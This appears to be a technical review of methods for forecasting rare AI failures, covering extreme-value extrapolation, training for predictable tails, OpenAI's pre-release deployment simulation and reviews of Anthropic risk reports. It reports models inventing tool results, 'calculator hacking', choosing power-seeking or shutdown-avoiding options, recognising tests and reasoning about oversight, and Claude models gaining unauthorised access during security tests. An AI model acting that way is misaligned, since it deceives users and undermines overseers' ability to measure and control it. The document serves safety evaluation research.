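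Whether the nested method or recombining activations did better depended on the penalty. When overestimates and underestimates by the same factor were penalized about equally, the nested method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, recombining activations did better on all three. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the noisiest reference values, the nested method no longer consistently did better under the roughly equal penalty. It still did better at every model size on tokens that had appeared 50 to 200 times, for which the reference error is at most 14%.

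Where brute force is out of reach, an evaluator cannot confirm an estimate just by repeating it and getting a similar answer. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, repeated runs of the nested method on the same token typically differed by a factor of less than 1.3, but the method's errors varied between tokens by factors of 5 to more than 1,000. Much of the problem seems to come from the assumed distribution of activations. In a small test on hexadecimal inputs, assuming a normal distribution made the estimates for 92% of tokens at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 8% under the heavier-tailed distribution they normally used. Repeating the estimate would not reveal this error because every run uses the same assumption.

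## Experiments that extrapolate to failures not yet seen

Reweighted sampling requires producing failures, which takes an altered model, many queries or a search for inputs that cause them. A developer may have only a modest set of test prompts, none of which caused a failure. The developer could then extrapolate from the prompts that came closest to failure, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record.

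### From near misses to a forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this idea to language models in four steps:

1. For each of m test prompts, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. About i/(m + 1) of all prompts should score above the i-th highest. Then fit a straight line, log(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b.
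4. Extend the line to the rarity 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment. The forecast score is −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability.

The target is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. This is a quantile, so it is elicitable, unlike the worst possible score. It also differs from the highest score among n actual prompts, which varies from sample to sample and exceeds the target about 63% of the time.

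For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, the tenth riskiest has a 0.01% chance, and the eight in between fall on a straight line. The score rises by 0.29 from the tenth riskiest prompt, with a rarity of about 1 in 100, to the riskiest, at about 1 in 1,000, so the line rises by 0.29 for every further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Rarity of the prompt | Score on the line | Chance of a harmful answer |
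|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1 in a million | −1.07 | 5.4% |

For a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the forecast is 2.1%. The developer can also use the line to estimate how many prompts exceed a given probability, or to add up the risk over all prompts. If this line described every prompt, 100,000 prompts answered once each would have slightly more than an even chance of producing at least one harmful answer, even though hardly any prompt has more than a 2% chance.

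### Results on held-out prompts

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, p was the probability that the tested model would give one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling any answers. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and compared the forecasts with results on much larger held-out sets. As a simpler baseline, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

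| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the held-out prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one target answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. But many of these misses involved tiny probabilities, and the average error in the probability itself was below 2 percentage points.

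The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues compare this with an ideal of 50%, but a forecaster who knew the one-in-n score exactly would be below the highest held-out score 63% of the time. The method therefore leans towards overestimates more than their comparison suggests, which is the safer error for a developer.

The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those containing a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability among up to 10,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for reusing the highest probability from the test. The forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest probability was below 50% in the test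 but above 50% among the held-out prompts.

The method also worked on prompts that nobody had designed to cause harm. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average, while forecasts from the normal curve were off by 12. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions or summarized them in similar ways. Multiple-choice answers may also be a weak guide to what a model does in open-ended tasks.

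None of these experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires six, which is twice as far on a log scale, although Jones and colleagues expect that forecasting for billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot".

### Two assumptions behind the line

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions that the forecast needs. The first is that the tail stays straight out to the deployment size. Extreme value theory only partly supports this. It shows that the highest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three families of curves, but Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel family, partly by analogy with the smooth scaling laws seen in training language models.

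A tail can belong to that family and still curve. In the normal distribution, which belongs to it, one draw in 100 exceeds 2.33 standard deviations and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A line through those two points puts the one-in-100,000 value at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26. For tails that fall off more slowly than an exponential curve, the forecast is too low instead.

The second assumption is that the test set contains every kind of prompt that produces the worst scores. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 in the worked example uses an unusual cipher and gets a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about five. The developer would forecast 2.1% when the true figure was 50%. Fitting a better curve wouldn't help, because the scores of ordinary prompts carry no information about the cipher.

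### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error (the forecast minus the highest score in deployment) into three main parts. The first is noise, which has the same distribution for every model once adjusted for the spread of that model's tail. The method assigns a fixed rarity to each of the ten highest test scores, but their actual rarities depend on which prompts happened to be in the test. On average, this makes the line rise too steeply, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

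Forecasts from small tests are noisy. With 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the forecast extrapolates 20-fold in rarity. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the typical error is as big as the rise in score over a 25-fold change in rarity. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the average bias exactly, but much of the random error remains.

The other two parts depend on the model. Curvature of the tail can raise or lower the forecast, while a kind of prompt missing from the test can only lower it. For tails that are far from exponential, such as those with a hard upper limit, a further remainder can be as large as the noise.

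Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The score was based on the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven open models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the highest actual probability was a median of 5 to 246 times the forecast over 200 random draws, depending on the model. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

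This result is less serious than it sounds, because each test had only 44 prompts and the figures come from the least favourable deployment size for each model. The direction of the error also depended on the size of the test, so a developer can't correct it with a standard safety margin. With the smallest Qwen model and a closely related set of prompts, forecasts for ten times as many prompts as the test used were too low on average from 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and clearly too high from 25,000.

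### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly split a set of prompts into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, use the test part to forecast the highest scores in the deployment part, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

They tried this in two artificial settings, both designed so that the test data usually lacks a rare, dangerous kind of case. In the first, a small language model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of prompts are attacks optimized against it. In the second, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of layouts are full of traps. The table shows the factor by which squared error fell on passwords and layouts held out from training. Calibration means correcting the forecasts with a formula fitted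 to earlier errors.

| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | Below 6 | 6 |
| Training only to reduce risk | Below 6 | 15 |
| Training for predictability | About 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictability, then calibration | About 75 | 52 |

In the password game, the typical error fell from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3. On the grid, training for predictability had no advantage over ordinary training until calibration was added to both. With calibration, the factors were 52 for predictability training and 26 for ordinary training.

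A model could also become predictable by becoming more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, raising the risk of ordinary prompts raises the forecast, bringing it closer to the actual risk of the worst prompts. This happened in an early version of the password game with no safeguard. The forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest chance of leaking a held-out password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

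The main safeguard is a filter on the training signal that lets a prompt's score influence the model only when the change would lower that score. All prompts share the same model, so an update for one prompt can still raise the risk for another. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore also measured risk directly. In the early version, adding the filter reduced the risk but more than doubled the squared error. Both improved in the final version, which made several other changes, including a new random split at every step. In that version, the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

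Pushing all the scores down this far can also squeeze them together, which can shrink the forecast error even if the tail is no straighter. In one set of runs on a harder version of the game, the squared error fell by a factor of 185. But when Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the trained tail to roughly its original spread, the error was five times larger than before training.

They therefore developed a method that limits how far the scores fall and how much their spread changes. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. Most of this gain remained after rescaling, so these smaller factors are better evidence that training can straighten a tail.

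### Is the forecast still independent evidence?

Fresh prompts can still prove a forecast for a trained model wrong, so Schwarzer and Niekum's results on held-out passwords are real tests. But a straight tail is weaker evidence after training than before. If an untrained model's scores happen to follow a line out to 891 prompts, there is some reason to expect the line to continue. The same fit is little evidence about what happens at a million prompts when training has straightened the tail out to 891, because training never reached that depth.

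Training a model against a score can also make the score a worse measure of harm. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and in 170 of those the leak came after the first token. The trained model never leaked it.

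They also applied five forecasting methods not used in training, and the squared error fell by factors of 153 to 632. Most of these methods are close variants of the original, such as fitting the line to 5 or 20 scores instead of 10, so this check is less independent than the one with longer replies.

Another experiment shows why outside checks are necessary. In Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempt to train on WildChat prompts, forecasts improved in all 12 runs, but the models stopped working. Most of the replies the researchers inspected consisted of asterisks. They had applied the penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour to the wrong token, and they do not count these runs as evidence for their method. With the gentler method and the penalty on the correct token, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

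The training also requires large sets of scored prompts that include the rare dangerous kinds, so a developer who has them has already found the failures. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful for making many later forecasts from small tests of similar tasks.

### Forecasting the risk of new wordings

Angell and colleagues made a forecast without fitting a line. They put a random 30% of their 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests in a test set, and used the estimated probabilities of harm to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If a share F of test rewordings have a probability of harm at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new rewordings exceeds it is

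1 − Fⁿ.

This is the formula for the probability of at least one failure in n uses, with 1 − F as the failure rate. The predictions closely matched the results on the held-out rewordings at several thresholds.

This was an easier test than those of Jones and colleagues because the held-out set was only a little over twice the size of the test set. The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst result in the test set. If no rewording in that set exceeds a threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for every n.

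The random split also made the two sets very similar. With 25 rewordings per request, the chance that a given request has none in the test set is about 1 in 7,500, so almost certainly all 309 requests appeared in both sets. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests. To test it on new requests, an evaluator would have to put all rewordings of each request in the same set.

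Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with the straight-line method to forecast the probability of any harmful answer, rather than the probability of one fixed sentence. That would fix a weakness in Jones and colleagues' measurements, but the forecast would still depend on the same two assumptions.

### What a held-out split can test

A random split gives the test set and the larger held-out set the same distribution of prompts. If a forecast from the test set succeeds on the held-out set, this shows that the method can extrapolate within that distribution, up to the size of the held-out set. The experiment can reveal a kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in the held-out set, as in the password game, though not a kind that is absent from both.

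Making test prompts resemble real ones on average isn't enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of difference and still have arbitrarily different one-in-n scores. In their example, deployment also includes a much riskier kind of case, at a rate of only two in n.

An evaluator can get some idea of the danger by leaving out whole kinds of prompt instead of random prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum did this in the password game by drawing the test prompts only from the mildest of five attack families and the deployment prompts from the other four. The typical error of the untrained model's forecast rose from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Training on the same uneven split reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59, but only because the training data included the four families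 the tests lacked. An evaluator could leave out each known family in turn and see how far the forecasts fall short, though an attack nobody has thought of could be worse than any known one.

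## Forecasts checked against deployed systems

These experiments used held-out prompts in place of a real deployment. A developer can run a harder test by recording a forecast before releasing the model, then counting failures in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at OpenAI, with forecasts for 20 kinds of failure in GPT-5.4.

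### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers drew user messages at random from conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, kept each conversation up to that message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another OpenAI model, with a separate prompt for each category, then marked the replies that failed. Eleven categories cover disallowed content, such as hate, and nine cover mostly misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool. The forecast for each category is the share of replies marked as failures in it.

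After the release, the researchers applied the same judge to about 700,000 real conversations from GPT-5.4's second and third weeks of use. The forecast and the outcome therefore both measure how often the judge flags a failure. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both, the forecast can match the outcome even though both differ from the true failure rate. The sample included only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and it excluded business customers, developers' applications and conversations with attached files.

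Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that every rate is unchanged from GPT-5.2. The other uses OpenAI's usual tests on hard prompts, which cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. They converted the test scores to rates using a line fitted, on log scales, to the scores and real rates of three earlier models.

### What the researchers registered, and when

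Williams and colleagues filed a first set of forecasts in a public registry on 6 March 2026, a date they say was before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed an amendment with new forecasts. They did not change the categories, the measurement period, the hypotheses or the statistical tests. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, the day after they filed the new forecasts.

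After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors in their inputs. They had miscalculated the hard-prompt forecasts, and correcting this made that rival method stronger. They had also miscopied the rate at which GPT-5.2 invents facts, entering 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The table gives the p-values for tests of whether the simulation is more accurate than each rival method.

| Version | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against hard prompts |
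|---|---|---|
| 6 March forecasts | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the two errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers made both corrections even though they weakened the simulation's results. They also write that the final comparison with hard prompts should not count as confirmatory, although its p-value is below 0.05. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered and does not mention the amendment.

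### Results in favour of the simulation

Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across 60 category-release pairs. Only 20 of these were blind forecasts, all for GPT-5.4. The other 40 came from applying the method to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the outcomes already existed.

The correlation is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some failures are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the judge flagged invented facts about 70 times as often as extremism. Any forecast that roughly identifies which failures are common will have a high correlation with the observed rates. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

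The evidence is better on the direction of change. In 13 cases, the real rate for a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model had failed any of them, so they gave no direction. Four of the 13 cases are from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

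Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall may be easier than predicting the rate itself, because it only requires comparing two simulated rates, one for each model. If the simulation understates both by the same factor, the error cancels. The simulated rate for hate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

Forecasts based on hard prompts can also be far from the real failure rate. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.2, so the fitted line forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 12.0. The real rate was 11.4, only slightly lower than GPT-5.2's.

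### No better than assuming no change

The researchers compared the simulation with GPT-5.2's rates by log loss, averaged over all replies. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. They tested the difference with a comparative backtest like those proposed for banks. For each category, they subtracted the log loss of GPT-5.2's rates from the simulation's, then reversed the signs of these differences in every possible combination. In 66% of combinations, the average was at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one, giving a p-value of 0.66.

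The largest miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0 and the observed rate was 35.2. These three numbers are enough to recompute the difference in log loss, with one term for the replies that failed and one for the rest:

0.000352 × log(11.0/1.7) + 0.999648 × log(0.999890/0.999983) = 0.000657 − 0.000093 = 0.000564.

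The published figure is 0.000570, and rounding in the forecast of 1.7 is enough to explain the gap. The table compares this category with four others. A positive difference means the simulation did worse than GPT-5.2's rates.

| Category | Forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | Observed | Difference in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +0.000996 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −0.000974 |
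| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +0.000570 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | −0.000060 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | −0.000014 |

The differences across all 20 categories add up to +0.000646, so the first three rows largely decide the result. Without the row for invented facts, the total would favour the simulation. The copying mistake was in that row, and correcting it accounts for the whole change between the second and third versions of this test. The test also had little power, because with differences of these sizes the simulation could have reached the 5% level only if it had beaten the old rates in all three of the largest categories.

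Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in the categories that changed most. Its forecast was closer than GPT-5.2's rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But this split favours the simulation by construction, because using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast assumes no change, which must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11 categories. Nobody can know before the release which categories will be in which group, either.

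### Ratio errors and log loss

Most of the paper describes errors as ratios. A forecast of 10 when the rate is 20 is off by a factor of 2, and so is a forecast of 40. The researchers prefer this measure because they care more about large multiples than about absolute differences. For the tests, they switched to log loss, which fits the way the counts arise. They note that log loss is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true rate, a property the ratio error lacks.

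Suppose a failure occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies in half of all weeks and 40 times in the other half, so the overall rate is 25. A forecast of 25 is off by a factor of 2.5 in the first kind of week and 1.6 in the second, for an average of 2.05. A forecast of 20 is off by a factor of 2 in both. A forecaster scored by average ratio error should therefore forecast 20, even though the overall rate is 25.

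Sampling noise has a similar effect on rare failures. Williams and colleagues add half a failure to every count so that ratios stay finite when a count is zero. If the true rate is 1 per 100,000 and the sample has 100,000 replies, the forecast with the lowest expected ratio error is about 1.34 per 100,000.

Log loss penalizes a given ratio error roughly in proportion to how common the failure is. The forecast for invented facts was off by a factor of 2.5 but added more log loss than the forecast for calculator hacking, which was off by a factor of 21. The forecast for extremism was off by a factor of 3.5 and added very little. The registered test therefore mostly measured accuracy on the most common failures, which are not the most serious ones.

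The researchers could have used Wu and Hilton's penalty for rare tokens, which depends only on the ratio and is also consistent for the rate. Applied to the published rates for GPT-5.4, this penalty averages about 1.0 for the simulation and 0.37 for the old rates, so the simulation again does worse, but this time only because of calculator hacking. Without that category, the averages are 0.21 for the simulation and 0.33 for the old rates, whereas under log loss the old rates would still be slightly ahead. Here too, the ranking depends on the score, so a developer has to decide beforehand whether one very large error on a rare failure should outweigh many small successes.

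### Where the errors came from

A simulated rate can be wrong because the conversations are out of date or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Since the model and the conversations are the same, any difference between the simulated and real rates, apart from sampling noise, must come from the simulation.

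The largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real service, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but the new version of the method needs its own test.

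Changes in what people ask mattered less for the largest errors, though in the typical category, failure rates varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so not all of this variation comes from the users. The researchers conclude that it may be better to replay only the most recent conversations.

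Simulation is harder still when a model works as an agent, running commands and editing files. Replaying a session on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. The researchers instead had a second model simulate the response to each command. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

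This work used about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. When the researchers replayed the sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the failure rates were close to the real ones. The paper does not compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the model's later behavior.

### Earlier releases and later ones

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence because the researchers made them when the outcomes were already available, but they are still informative about typical errors. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted violent wrongdoing at a rate of 6.2 per 100,000, when the real rate was 24.9. It also predicted that sexual content would fall to 37.8, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. This was the only miss among the 13 large changes. Over all three releases, according to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the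 worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

OpenAI has since included forecasts of this kind in its system cards, but a pipeline change after GPT-5.5 kept it from fairly checking the first one. A developer can compare a forecast with outcomes only if it keeps the old judge and procedure running until the outcomes arrive.

### How rare a failure the data can reveal

The researchers also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. An automated audit searched the real conversations for new kinds and found none.

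To set the threshold, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit always notices a new behaviour that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new behaviours. They allowed at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, and so at most 0.5% for each. A behaviour expected to appear 20 times has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The threshold is therefore 20 cases in 700,000, or 0.00286%.

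The first of these assumptions is the weakest. The main evidence for it is that the audit, run afterwards on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. This was an easy case because calculator hacking was very common in GPT-5.1. If the auditing model doesn't recognise a behaviour as misaligned, the audit won't count it, even if it appears thousands of times.

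Much rarer failures are harder to check because they require larger samples. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 7% chance of appearing at least once among 700,000. It would take 200 million conversations to see it 20 times on average. Yet a service with 10 million conversations a day would average one such failure a day. The simulations before release use smaller samples than the check afterwards, and OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

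Williams and colleagues suggest using reweighted sampling to find rarer failures, but say it wouldn't help with those that depend on new abilities old conversations never required.

### Whether models recognise the simulation

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a forecast of its misbehaviour based on that test will be too low. The researchers therefore gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. They also used a monitor to check the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer, for reasoning about oversight.

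| Source of the conversation | GPT-5.2 called it an evaluation | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Two private OpenAI benchmarks were at 98.9% and 99.5% in the first column. GPT-5.2 seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms on real traffic involved people trying out the model or asking for homework help.

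The first column measures what GPT-5.2 could tell when asked. The AIME row shows that a model can easily recognise a test while hardly ever mentioning oversight in its reasoning. For forecasting, the important comparison is between the first two rows, which are so close that this classifier could barely help a model distinguish a replay from real use. A better classifier might help more.

By the reasoning behind Santos-Grueiro's bound, even with this small gap, a model's failure rates in simulation and in use could differ by up to 0.26 percentage points if its behaviour changed only according to this classifier's output. That difference, 260 per 100,000, is larger than nearly all of the rates in the study. The accuracy of the forecasts is better evidence than the small gap that these models' rates did not differ by that much.

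### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in the public WildChat collection. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 across three models, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would have the lower failure rate, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

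An outside auditor would usually also lack the model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

An outsider can therefore make rough forecasts and use the same conversations to compare models from different companies. But only the developer can check the forecasts, or let someone else check them, because the observed rates come from private traffic.

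### Claims about catastrophe

The failures discussed so far are common enough to count, but developers also make claims about catastrophic harm, for which no outcomes exist to score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its central claims in words rather than numbers. One is that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely" in Anthropic's models, and the supporting claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low".

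These phrases can't be scored without a number, but numbers alone would not help much. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. Every year without a catastrophe gives the second forecaster the better score, even if the first is right. Even a century without one would only weakly favor the second forecast, because the probability of that outcome is 37% under the first and 90% under the second, and the models would have changed many times by then.

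Outsiders can instead examine the argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, has done so several times. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they considered the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence.

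Reviewers can agree with a conclusion but reject the argument for it, which has no equivalent in a backtest. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. In November, with much more access to internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. More data could settle whether they had crossed it, if the threshold is precise enough, but could not settle the chance of a catastrophe.

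In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of verifying companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute and nobody has settled how to measure the risk. She would rather have outside investigators produce and publish evidence in enough detail for readers to reach their own conclusions.

Less serious incidents do leave records, but the count depends on which records people search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts,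 had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four cases and nothing else as severe. The rate was about 1 in 47,000 in the first search and about 1 in 120 million in the larger scan. Neither rate predicts how often this will happen in use, because Anthropic chose the transcripts to find incidents rather than sampling them from ordinary work.
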